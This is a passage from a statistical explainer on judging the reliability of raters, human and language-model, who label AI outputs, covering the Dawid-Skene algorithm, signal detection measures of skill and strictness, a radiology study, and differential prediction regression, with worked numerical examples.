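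| Agreement with the same model's scores under reworded instructions | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Internal consistency was high, with a median of 0.91 out of 1, but it was unrelated to validity across the full set. Lin explains that a model can rate all eight symptoms consistently from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. Among raters built on the same model, internal consistency did correlate with validity, at a median of 0.51. Agreement between repeated runs of the same rater tracked validity about as well as agreement across rewordings, at 0.76.

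Checking consistency across rewordings worked better for detecting bad raters than for choosing good ones. For each model, Lin picked the configuration that was most consistent across rewordings. This choice beat a fixed, sensible default in only 5 of 11 models, and the two had almost equal validity on average.

It's unclear how far this applies to people. A person may recognise a reworded question and repeat their earlier answer to appear consistent, which a language model with no memory of the first question can't do. The reactor prompts show that people do react to wording, but nobody tested whether the PluriHarms raters who reacted least were also the most accurate, because the dataset has no criterion to test them against.

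### Estimating truth and raters together

Agreement statistics treat all raters as equally trustworthy. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy and the true labels at the same time. Their original problem was inferring patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

The algorithm gives each rater an error table, also called a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each label given each possible truth. For approve/reject verdicts, the table amounts to the rater's sensitivity and specificity. It then works as follows:

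1. Guess the truths. The share of raters who approved an output can serve as the first guess of the probability that it is good.
2. Estimate each rater's error table as if those guesses were correct, counting an output that is probably good as partly good and partly bad.
3. Guess the truths again, giving more weight to raters whose tables show fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

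Suppose raters F, G and H each review six outputs. The last three columns show the estimated probability that each output is good.

| Output | F | G | H | First guess | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | approve | approve | reject | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | approve | approve | reject | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 4 | reject | reject | reject | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
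| 5 | reject | reject | reject | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | reject | approve | reject | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The first guesses add up to 2.67 good outputs and 3.33 bad ones. F approved outputs 1, 2 and 3, which account for 2.33 of the 2.67, so F's estimated sensitivity is 2.33/2.67, or 88%. The same method gives F a specificity of 80%, G a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%, and H a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 100%.

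Step 3 combines these figures by multiplying. For output 2, which F and G approved and H rejected:

- if it is good: 0.44 × 0.88 × 1.00 × 0.63 = 0.24
- if it is bad: 0.56 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.04

The first number in each line is the estimated share of all outputs that are good or bad, and the others are the probabilities of the three labels. The new estimated probability that output 2 is good is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or about 0.85. H's rejection has little effect on this estimate because H seems to reject most good outputs. After more rounds, the algorithm converges on estimates that F is perfect, G is too lenient (a specificity of 67%) and H is far too strict (a sensitivity of 33%).

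With three raters and two possible labels, the result here matches the majority vote. The method adds more when raters differ widely in accuracy, since one very accurate rater can then outweigh two who are close to guessing. It also shows the direction of each rater's errors, which an agreement percentage doesn't. The result depends on the starting point, because reversing every estimated true label and every rater's error table would fit the observed labels equally well. Starting from the majority vote assumes that most raters are right more often than wrong.

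### When two raters share an error

Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is valid only if raters err independently once the truth is fixed. In the example, if output 2 is bad and F misses the problem, G must be no more likely to miss it than if F had caught it. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption explicitly, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* calls the model a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful.

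Now suppose outputs 2 and 3 are bad because they contain a security flaw that F and G have never learned to look for. H was right to reject them, and H's other four verdicts were also right. F was wrong twice and G three times. The labels haven't changed, so the algorithm still marks F as perfect and H, the only rater with no errors, as the least reliable of the three.

The algorithm chooses the wrong explanation because it assumes that raters make errors independently. If H is right, F and G made the same two mistakes, which would be an unlikely coincidence for independent raters. Under the model, the best-fitting explanation in which F is right makes the table of labels about four times as probable as the best-fitting one in which H is right. More data of the same kind would increase this ratio, to about two million to one with sixty outputs in the same proportions. A developer could correct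 the error only with information from outside the labels, such as a security test of output 2.

Lin's data show how far from independent real raters can be, though these raters were again language models. When the more accurate raters each flagged as many participants as the questionnaire did, a rater disagreed with the questionnaire on 24% of participants. If two raters with that error rate had erred independently, they would have disagreed with each other on roughly 34% of participants, but they disagreed on only 18%. Errors in the questionnaire may explain some of this overlap, because whenever it is wrong about someone, every rater who is right appears to make the same mistake. Some interviews may also have misled nearly all the raters.

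If the stress hypothesis of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk is right, stress could lead human raters to make the same errors. Large labelling projects often rely on a few contractors, so many raters work under the same schedules and see the same distressing material. If these conditions shift most raters' preferences in the same direction, the Dawid–Skene algorithm will mark the unaffected raters as unreliable.

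If the hypothesis is right, preferences should drift during a session, especially after a run of sensitive prompts, and raters should shift together when the workload or instructions change. Labels that stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and instruction changes would count against it. Most public evidence of strain so far comes from content moderation, with little from ranking model answers.

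### Training on estimated reliability

Some researchers build reliability estimates into training. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves, but leave open whether this improves the trained model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm instead. Raters choose the first answer, the second or a tie, and the algorithm infers the true preference for each comparison. A rater's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of labelling correctly when the first answer is truly better, when the second is, and when the two tie. A rater who labelled at random would score 0.33.

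The method then discards comparisons that the algorithm classifies as ties, and trains most strongly on those where reliable raters agree. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, the algorithm classified 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple voting. Huang's team trained two small language models on two datasets using three standard training methods, each with and without this addition. They measured in three ways how often each model's answers beat a reference model's. The addition raised 32 of the 36 win rates and lowered four. With Direct Preference Optimization on MultiPref, one model's win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

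These gains suggest that the weighted labels are more useful for training, but not that the scores identify the accurate raters. Huang and colleagues tested the scores by how well the trained models performed, not on comparisons whose correct answers were known, and a score measures only how close a rater is to the consensus the algorithm inferred. Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so they treated everyone who gave the first label on an item as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Those scores therefore don't describe individual people.

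In MultiPref, the raters who scored below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few comparisons, too few for a stable estimate. Hard assignments could lower a score as well. Huang's team write that their method doesn't unfairly penalise people who label ambiguous comparisons, but the standard Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, adds one. It gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β, and the probability of a correct label is

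P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 labels an item with an ease of 1 correctly 88% of the time, but an item with an ease of 0.25 only 62% of the time. Including item ease lets the algorithm attribute some errors on hard medical questions to the questions rather than to the raters who happened to receive them. It still assumes that raters' remaining errors are independent, so it would still misjudge a rater like H.

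## Telling a strict rater from an unskilled one

Dawid and Skene's algorithm can show that a rater rejects most good outputs, but not why. The rater may have trouble telling good outputs from bad ones, or may see the difference clearly but approve only outputs that are beyond doubt. The developer needs to know which, because a new instruction may make a strict rater more lenient but won't teach an unskilled one to spot a bug. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures a rater's skill separately from their strictness.

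### Two numbers for each rater

The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, which one can picture as a point on a scale. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some incorrect answers look better than some correct ones. The rater approves an answer when the impression clears a bar. Skill is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect answers make, in units of their spread. Psychologists write it d′ and pronounce it "d-prime". Severity is the height of the bar, c, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. (Textbooks call the bar "the criterion", but it has nothing to do with the outcome that a label is meant to predict.)

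Nobody can observe impressions directly, but two rates are enough to estimate both numbers. The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the rater approves, which is the same as sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect answers that the rater approves, or one minus specificity. If impressions of both kinds of answer follow bell curves with the same spread, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

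d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Rater A approved 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, so A's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and A's c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A rater who guessed would have a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the bar is above the midpoint, so A is slightly strict.

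Suppose two more raters, B and C, judge the same 200 answers. These are different people from Raters B and C in the security example.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 100 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Incorrect answers approved, out of 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Skill (d′) | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.05 |
| Severity (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 89% | 95% | 70% |
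| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 85% | 78.5% | 70% |

A and B are almost equally skilled, but B sets the bar much higher. C has about half their skill and leans neither way.

If a rater lowers the bar, hits and false alarms both rise. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible bar gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. For a rater who guesses it is a straight diagonal, and the greater the skill, the further the curve bulges above that line. Severity determines where on the curve a rater sits. Under the equal-spread assumption, the formula for d′ gives the whole curve:

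| False-alarm rate | Hit rate on A and B's curve | Hit rate on C's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 41% |
| 30% | 95% | 70% |

If A became as strict as B, A's results would be nearly the same as B's. C can't match either of them by moving the bar. To let through only three incorrect answers, C would have to reject 80 of the 100 correct ones. The area under the curve summarises a rater's skill regardless of where the bar is set. It is the chance that the rater has a better impression of a random correct answer than of a random incorrect one, and it is 93% for A and B and 77% for C.

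### How one score misleads

B looks worse than A by accuracy but better by the share of approvals that are correct. Both differences come almost entirely from B's stricter threshold for approving an answer. A developer who used accuracy alone would mistake B's strictness for unreliability. The mistake could be worse on another batch, because accuracy also depends on the base rate. If 80% of the answers were correct, B's accuracy would drop to 67%, below C's 70%, and a cut-off between those figures would remove B, the skilled rater, and keep C, the unskilled one.

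A strict rater can also look skilled when judged by a single score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks an assistant had supposedly made. Together, the models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations, however detailed the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of sound recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. That model would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only faulty recommendations.

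Researchers studying people have also had trouble telling a change in strictness from a change in skill. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with the wrong mix of test items, the game could appear to work purely because players became more or less inclined to call items true. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) used ROC analysis in *Re-examining the bad news game* and found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

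### When d-prime itself favours the strict

Separating skill from severity requires the model of impressions to be roughly right. One way to test it is to make a change that should move only the bar and check whether d′ stays the same. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI, after being told that either 20% or 80% of them were. Excluding comparisons where the models gave nearly the same answer to everything, the bar moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. Other changes can move skill and the bar together, as Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random.

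Unequal spread is a more serious problem for comparing raters. If correct answers vary more than incorrect ones in the impression they make, d′ is too high for strict raters and too low for lenient ones. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give an example in which the true skill is 1.18 but d′ is 1.33 with a strict bar and 0.67 with a lenient one. They also re-analysed 11 datasets of people reporting whether they had seen a faint pattern or letter. Impressions spread about 1.4 to 1.5 times as widely when the target was present, and the stricter people were, the more d′ tended to overstate their skill.

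If correct answers had 1.5 times the spread of incorrect ones, the corrected skill of the three raters would be 2.00 for A, 1.77 for B and 1.03 for C. B would then be somewhat less skilled than A but far ahead of C. It's unclear whether code or safety labels have this asymmetry. One approve/reject rate per rater isn't enough to detect it, because many differently shaped curves pass through a single point. Scores from one to seven make it detectable, since each possible cut-off gives another point on the curve. Miyoshi and colleagues got extra points from response times by treating a fast answer as a confident one. Their skill estimates were close to those based on people's stated confidence.

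d′ is also hard to estimate for very strict raters, because they approve few incorrect answers. B approved only three, and approving two more would have lowered B's d′ from 2.13 to 1.90. If B had approved none, the formula would give an infinite d′. The usual correction is to add half an item to each count of approvals and one to each total, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

### What radiologists miss

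*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) is the largest attempt to separate skill from severity in real work. It uses chest X-rays from emergency departments at 104 units of the Veterans Health Administration, the US hospital system for military veterans. The main sample covers 4.66 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists from 1999 to 2015. For each patient, the researchers recorded whether the visit led to a diagnosis of pneumonia. They counted a case as missed if the patient went home without that diagnosis but received it within the next ten days.

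They could not observe false alarms. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it's often impossible to tell whether there was any pneumonia to treat, which is the selective labels problem again. As with raters D and E, random assignment helps, because about the same share of each radiologist's patients should have pneumonia. Chan and colleagues estimated this share at 5.1%, and the rest is subtraction. Consider two hypothetical radiologists, X and Y, with 1,000 patients each:

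| | Radiologist X | Radiologist Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia (the same by random assignment) | 51 | 51 |
| Diagnosed | 95 | 118 |
| Missed | 5 | 15 |
| Caught (pneumonia minus missed) | 46 | 36 |
| False alarms (diagnosed minus caught) | 49 | 82 |

X caught 90% of the pneumonia and Y caught 71%, but Y raised more false alarms. No single ROC curve can pass through both points, because moving along a curve never raises one rate while lowering the other. So if one rater is at least as good as the other at every threshold, X must be the more skilled. This ranking doesn't depend on the true share being 5.1%, which is useful because the raw data only narrow it to between 1.5% and 7.4%.

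X-rays usually went to whichever radiologist was on call rather than being assigned strictly at random, so the study compared radiologists at the same place and at similar times. It also examined 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders, such as age, temperature and past illnesses. These strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed, but only weakly predicted whether the assigned radiologist diagnosed often. The remaining imbalance between radiologists' patients was even smaller at 44 units where patients' ages were evenly distributed among radiologists, and the main result was slightly stronger there.

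If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, or at worst the same number. But Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, about 29 more for every 100 extra patients diagnosed. They tried all 1,024 combinations of ten groups of patient characteristics as controls, and none brought the figure close to zero.

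Estimating skill and severity required a model much like the one behind d′. Each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a threshold. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the condition. It averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The threshold depends on how much worse the radiologist considers a missed case than a false alarm. On average, radiologists acted as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad.

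Chan and colleagues then simulated radiologists who all had average skill but kept their own weighting of the two errors. The variation in miss rates fell by 78%, and the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%. When they gave everyone the same weighting instead, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29%, while the variation in miss rates hardly changed. So in this model most of the difference in missed cases comes from skill. The count of missed cases is imperfect because some patients may have gone elsewhere and some may have developed pneumonia only after the X-ray. But the main findings held for patients who relied heavily on the Veterans hospitals, and when only cases that led to a hospital admission counted as missed.

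### Why a less skilled reader may flag more

A radiologist who considers a missed case 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose pneumonia in any patient whose chance of having it is above 1/(1 + 6.7), or 13%. A skilled radiologist can see that most healthy patients are well below that threshold. A less skilled one is unsure about more patients, and so diagnoses more of them and still misses more cases. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Gentzkow says some doctors diagnose a lot of patients "because they just aren't sure".

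The figures for X and Y come from this model. Both use the average weighting, which treats one missed case as being as bad as 6.7 false alarms, but X's skill is 0.93 and Y's is 0.76. Each has chosen the best bar for that level of skill, so X diagnoses 9.5% of patients and Y diagnoses 11.8%. If a hospital made Y diagnose only 9.5%, Y would raise about 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients but miss about 3.3 more cases. Those misses are as bad as 22 false alarms, so the rule does slightly more harm than good. Chan and colleagues similarly found that even the best single bar for the whole group would have made outcomes worse. Raising skill would have helped far more. Pairing radiologists at random and pooling their signals would have closed 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis, assuming that the two made independent errors.

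A radiologist who readily diagnoses pneumonia is like a safety rater who readily marks outputs as unsafe. If developers tell raters that letting a harmful output through is much worse than blocking a harmless one, the less skilled raters may reasonably become the stricter ones. Strictness would then be a sign of low skill, and forcing every rater to the same rejection rate to correct for it could let more harm through. Nobody has shown this for raters of AI output, and the link doesn't always hold even for radiologists. A reader with almost no skill would put every patient's chance of pneumonia near the average of 5.1%, which is below the 13% threshold, and so would diagnose nobody. In the table of three raters, B is both strict and skilled. A developer therefore has to check strict raters against outcomes before deciding whether their strictness reflects low skill.

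### Harder items make a rater look worse

All of these comparisons fail if raters receive different material. Suppose raters J and K are equally skilled, each judging 95% of easy answers and 75% of hard ones correctly. If J's batch is 80% easy and K's is 80% hard, J will be right 91% of the time and K 79%. Switching from accuracy to d′ doesn't help, because d′ adjusts for severity but not for difficulty, so J's would be 2.68 and K's 1.61 even if both set the bar at the midpoint.

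Differences in the base rate can also mislead. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* points out that a radiologist who received sicker patients could have both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate than an equally skilled colleague. Chan and colleagues took this same pattern as a sign of low skill, so their conclusion depends heavily on how patients reached radiologists.

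Random assignment is the protection that needs the fewest labels, since each item needs only one. It makes batches alike on average, but only among raters who could have received the same items. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) shows how this condition can fail in US immigration courts. Earlier research had found that individual judges in Los Angeles granted asylum to between 9% and 81% of Chinese applicants, and treated the gap as evidence of inconsistency because courts assign cases at random. But some judges served in different years, and some were more likely to receive particular kinds of case, such as those with minors. To check whether judges stood out because of the cases they could receive, Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge only with others who held hearings on the same day. Of the seven judges who had differed most from the court's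 average among the 20 busiest in New York, only one looked less unusual after this correction.

Raters of AI output often rate different kinds of items. A developer may send medical questions only to nurses, or let raters skip tasks they find hard. A developer can check for this by testing whether a model can predict who rated an item from the item's features. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) did this for 21 judges. The model was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, so the judges' caseloads differed somewhat. This check can only detect differences in recorded features.

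If all raters label the same items, as A, B and C did, none of them can have a harder batch. Overlap also shows whether raters make the same mistakes, which random assignment doesn't. Auerbach and Sobel note that two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. However, fifty raters who all label the same items need 10,000 labels to cover just 200 items. Mixing a small shared set into everyone's ordinary work requires fewer repeat labels, but has the same caveats as planted items.

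Statistical adjustment tries to estimate difficulty from whatever overlap exists. The GLAD model gives each rater a single ability, so it can't separate strictness from lack of skill. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, give each rater a separate sensitivity and specificity, and each item a difficulty. In a simple version,

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

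where ability means the rater's sensitivity (in log-odds) if the item is truly positive and specificity if it is truly negative.

Han and colleagues tested several versions on two datasets. In one, five dentists had all checked the same 4,000 or so X-rays for decay. In the other, nearly 200 online workers had each judged some of about 3,000 sentence pairs. On both datasets, the version that best predicted held-out labels had separate terms for each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and for each item's difficulty and how sharply it divides able raters from weak ones. On the dental X-rays, versions with one ability per rater did much worse. The Dawid–Skene model, which has no term for difficulty, predicted more items with evenly split votes than there were. These tests compared how well the models describe the labels, so they don't show which model best identifies the accurate raters.

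All such models need some items that more than one rater has labeled. If K alone labels a set of items and gets many of them wrong, a developer can't tell from K's labels whether the items are hard or K is weak. The developer could measure difficulty another way, such as by how often AI models fail the same coding task, but a task that is hard for a model may be easy for a person. It's safer to assign most items at random among qualified raters and have every rater label a small shared set. The model then only has to adjust for the differences that remain.

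## Comparing how well labels predict across raters and content types

Skill and severity describe how a rater responds to good and bad outputs. A developer who relies on the labels also needs to compare what each rater's approvals and rejections predict. Psychologists worked out how to compare such predictions between groups when they checked whether college admissions tests predicted equally well for Black and white students.

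### From admissions tests to testing standards

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, used regression lines to predict students' college grades from their scores on the SAT, a US admissions test. Under Cleary's definition, a test is biased for a group if a single line fitted to all students consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that group. At two colleges in the eastern United States, the lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At a third, in the southwest, the common line predicted higher grades than Black students earned, so Cleary called the test slightly biased in their favour. Three colleges were too few to draw conclusions about the whole country. Temp (1971), a follow-up also called *Test Bias*, made the comparison at 13. Researchers still name the method after Cleary and usually cite the 1968 journal version.

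The method later entered professional testing standards. Three US bodies, for education research, psychology and educational measurement, have published these jointly since 1966, according to AERA's page for the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). The 1985 edition warned that decisions could be biased if users interpret a score the same way for everyone when slopes, intercepts or scatter around the lines differ between groups. The 2014 edition describes comparing the slopes and intercepts of two groups, or looking for systematic departures from a common line in any number of groups. The second approach suits a labelling project with dozens of raters. As Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce note in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, the same edition warns against relying on correlations when groups have unequal means and variances.

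### Why equal correlations can hide unequal predictions

Differential prediction means that the same label implies a different expected outcome in different groups. Write Y for the criterion, X for the label and G for the group, which may be a rater or a content type. There is no differential prediction if

E(Y | X, G) = E(Y | X)

Once you know the label, also knowing the group doesn't change the expected outcome. Differential validity concerns only the correlation between X and Y, and either can occur without the other.

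A rater's scores can correlate more strongly with expert grades on one type of content than on another simply because the scores vary more there. Suppose a rater scores answers from one to seven, and experts later grade the same answers. The same line relates scores to expected grades on both code and medical advice, so a score of five implies the same expected grade on both. Each extra point from the rater raises the expected grade by half a point, and grades scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1. If the rater's scores have a standard deviation of 2 on code and 1 on medical advice, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.45.

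If the scores vary equally but the experts rate medical answers one point lower than code at every score, the correlations are equal. A common line still predicts expert ratings that are too high for medical answers and too low for code.

Data from a US government aptitude test for job applicants show that the two notions can give different results. The National Academies Press chapter *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* (1989) covers 72 studies of the test, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority employees. On average, test scores correlated with job performance at 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for nonminority employees. The slope was steeper for nonminority employees in 47 of the 72 studies. The slopes differed significantly in only two, but most studies were too small to detect a modest difference. Among the other 70 studies, the intercepts differed significantly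 in 26, and the nonminority line was higher in 25 of those.

A common regression line slightly overstated Black employees' performance, although someone who saw only the correlations might guess that the test understated it. The median overstatement was 0.13 standard deviations for Black employees with an average score. Performance mostly meant supervisors' ratings, which the committee that ran the analysis warned could be racially biased. If they were, the overstatement might reflect that bias instead of a difference in job performance.

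### One equation for two raters

In an admissions study, each row of data is a student. In an audit of raters, each row is a model output with one rater's label. To compare two raters, set G to 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and fit

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

Analysts call this a moderated regression, because G can change (moderate) the relation between X and Y. With Rater A as the reference, the 200 coding answers from earlier give these coefficients:

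| Coefficient | Meaning | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Share correct among answers A rejected | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| b1 | How much higher that share is among answers A approved | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| b2 | Second rater's share correct among rejected answers, minus A's | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| b3 | Second rater's slope, minus A's | −0.05 | −0.31 |

For an answer C approved, all four terms apply: 0.18 + 0.71 + 0.12 − 0.31 = 0.70. That is the 70% found before.

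In the equation above, b2 is the gap at a label of 0. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2023) describes such coefficients as averages across the range of the other variable, but that holds only if the developer first subtracts the mean from each label. For C, the gap is +0.12 among rejected answers but −0.19 among approved ones, so the average is slightly negative.

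The usual procedure compares three versions of the equation. The first leaves out both terms with G and so fits one common line. The second adds b2, which allows two parallel lines, and the third adds b3 as well, which frees the slopes. The tests then run in this order:

1. Do separate lines fit better than the common line? If not, stop. Starting here limits false alarms from running several tests.
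2. Do separate lines fit better than parallel ones? If so, the slopes differ.
3. If the slopes don't differ, do parallel lines fit better than the common line? If so, the intercepts differ.

Analysts compare slopes before intercepts because the gap between two regression lines is constant only if the lines are parallel. Some skip the first step and start with slopes, as the National Academies committee did.

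If A, B and C had produced these results on separate batches of 200 answers, the first test would give a p-value of 0.045 for A and B, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 4.5% of the time if the two raters shared one line. Their slopes would not differ detectably (p = 0.55), but their intercepts would (p = 0.016), with parallel lines 0.09 apart. For A and C, the first test would give a p-value of 0.001 and the slope test 0.0002. Because their slopes differ, the gap between their lines would vary, and there would be no single intercept gap to test.

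### What the three lines mean

Across all 600 labels, 83% of approved answers and 26% of rejected answers are correct, and these two percentages define the common line.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Common line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (share correct if rejected) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Slope | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Share correct if approved | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
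| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.40 | |

The common line underpredicts outcomes for both B's approvals and B's rejections. B approves only answers that look clearly right, so B's approvals are unusually trustworthy and B's rejections include many good answers. B's severity therefore shows up as a difference in intercept.

The arithmetic confirms this. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, recall that predictive bias depends on three things: the groups' difference on the predictor, their difference on the criterion, and the strength of the relation between the two. For parallel lines:

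intercept gap = difference in mean outcome − slope × difference in mean label

A and B judged the same answers, so their mean outcomes are equal. B approved 31.5% and A 45%, and the best-fitting parallel lines have a slope of 0.69. The gap between the lines is 0 − 0.69 × (0.315 − 0.45) = 0.09, which is due entirely to B's lower approval rate.

B's correlation (0.61) is lower than A's (0.70), even though their d′ is almost the same, because B is stricter. A correlation of 1 would require approving exactly the 100 correct answers. B approved only 63 answers, so B's correlation could have been at most 0.68, even if all 63 had been correct. A approved 90, so A's could have reached 0.90. If A became as strict as B, A's correlation would also fall to about 0.61. A cut-off on correlation can therefore remove B for being strict, as a cut-off on accuracy can.

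C's lower slope is more serious because it means that C's approvals are weaker evidence of a good answer than A's, and C's rejections are weaker evidence of a bad one. Reinterpreting C's labels wouldn't restore the missing information, though a developer could still use them with less weight. C's intercept is almost the same as B's, but B rejects good answers because B's bar is high, while C rejects them because C often can't tell them from bad ones. A developer therefore can't tell a strict rater from an unskilled one by the intercept alone.

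### Where the comparison with testing strains

In admissions, one test measures different groups of students. Comparing content types works the same way, since one rater labels two kinds of item. When comparing raters, however, each rater is in effect a separate test that the developer applies to outputs. If the common line is too low for B, B doesn't lose out, but the developer undervalues the outputs B has judged and may discard good ones.

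Admissions studies also tend to compare two groups at a time, while a labelling project may have hundreds of raters. Austin and French made a larger comparison in *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations*, predicting mathematics achievement from students' confidence in mathematics across 68 countries and regions. They corrected the slopes and intercepts for each group, and the corrections made the most difference where the bias was largest. But the more groups a developer compares, the more will stand out by chance.

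Binary labels can't show whether the relation between label and outcome is curved, because a line always passes exactly through two points. Each rater's standard for approval also affects the slope and intercept of that line. An approval from B reflects a higher standard than an approval from A, whereas an SAT score of 600 comes from the same scoring rules whoever takes the test.

With pairwise choices, X records whether the rater chose the first answer and Y whether the first answer was better. If the developer shuffles the order, the first answer is better about half the time. A rater who picks the better answer 80% of the time and favours neither position has an intercept of 0.20 and a slope of 0.60. For such a rater, accuracy determines both numbers, so there is no equivalent of severity. The closest thing to severity in pairwise choices is a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first.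 If both answers pass the tests, or both fail, the pair has no criterion value unless the developer grades the answers more finely.

The statistics are also harder when raters label the same items. If A, B and C all label the same 200 answers, the data have 600 rows but only 200 outcomes, so a standard test gives a wrong measure of how strong the evidence is. A developer can draw answers at random with replacement, keeping all of each answer's labels together, then refit the lines, and repeat this many times to see how much the gaps vary. Adding a separate term for each item, as many analyses do, would not work here because an item's outcome is the same in every row, so the item terms would predict it perfectly.

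### Many raters and many content types

A multilevel logistic model handles binary outcomes, many raters and several content types at once. It predicts the log-odds that an output is good, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. For rater r and content type k:

log-odds(Y = 1) = (b0 + u_r + c_k + w_rk) + (b1 + v_r + d_k + z_rk) × X

The first bracket is the intercept and the second is the slope. Each starts from an average (b0 or b1) and adds one adjustment for the rater, one for the content type, and one for that rater on that content type. The model treats the rater adjustments as draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates from the data. It therefore pulls the estimates for raters with few labels towards the average (shrinkage).

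The last adjustment, z_rk, helps detect a rater whose labels are informative about one kind of content but not another. Suppose the average intercept is −1, the average slope is 3, and the intercept adjustments are 0. When an average rater approves an output of average content, the log-odds that it is good are 2, or a probability of 88%. If a rater's slope is 0.5 above average, and d_k and z_rk are both 0 for code, the log-odds after that rater approves code are 2.5, or 92%. On medical advice, all raters' labels are less informative (d_k = −1), and this rater's are even less so (z_rk = −1.5). The log-odds after an approval are therefore −1 + 3 + 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0, or 50%. Without z_rk, the model would have predicted 82%.

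Changing to log-odds can also change which rater has the steeper slope. The odds that an answer is correct are 36 times as high after an approval as after a rejection for A, 48.5 times for B and 5.4 times for C. B's slope is slightly lower than A's on the probability scale but slightly higher on the log-odds scale, so the small difference between them is no evidence that B's labels carry less information. C's slope is much lower on both scales.

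### A biased label or a missing variable

Parallel regression lines with different intercepts are harder to interpret when the groups consist of different items. Suppose a rater's approvals and rejections both turn out better on code than on medical advice, by the same margin. The rater may be too generous with medical advice, but the gap may also come from something the regression leaves out.

Say the outputs come from a stronger and a weaker AI model, and the rater's labels mean the same thing on both content types once the model is known:

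| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers that are good | 90% | 70% |
| Rejected answers that are good | 40% | 20% |

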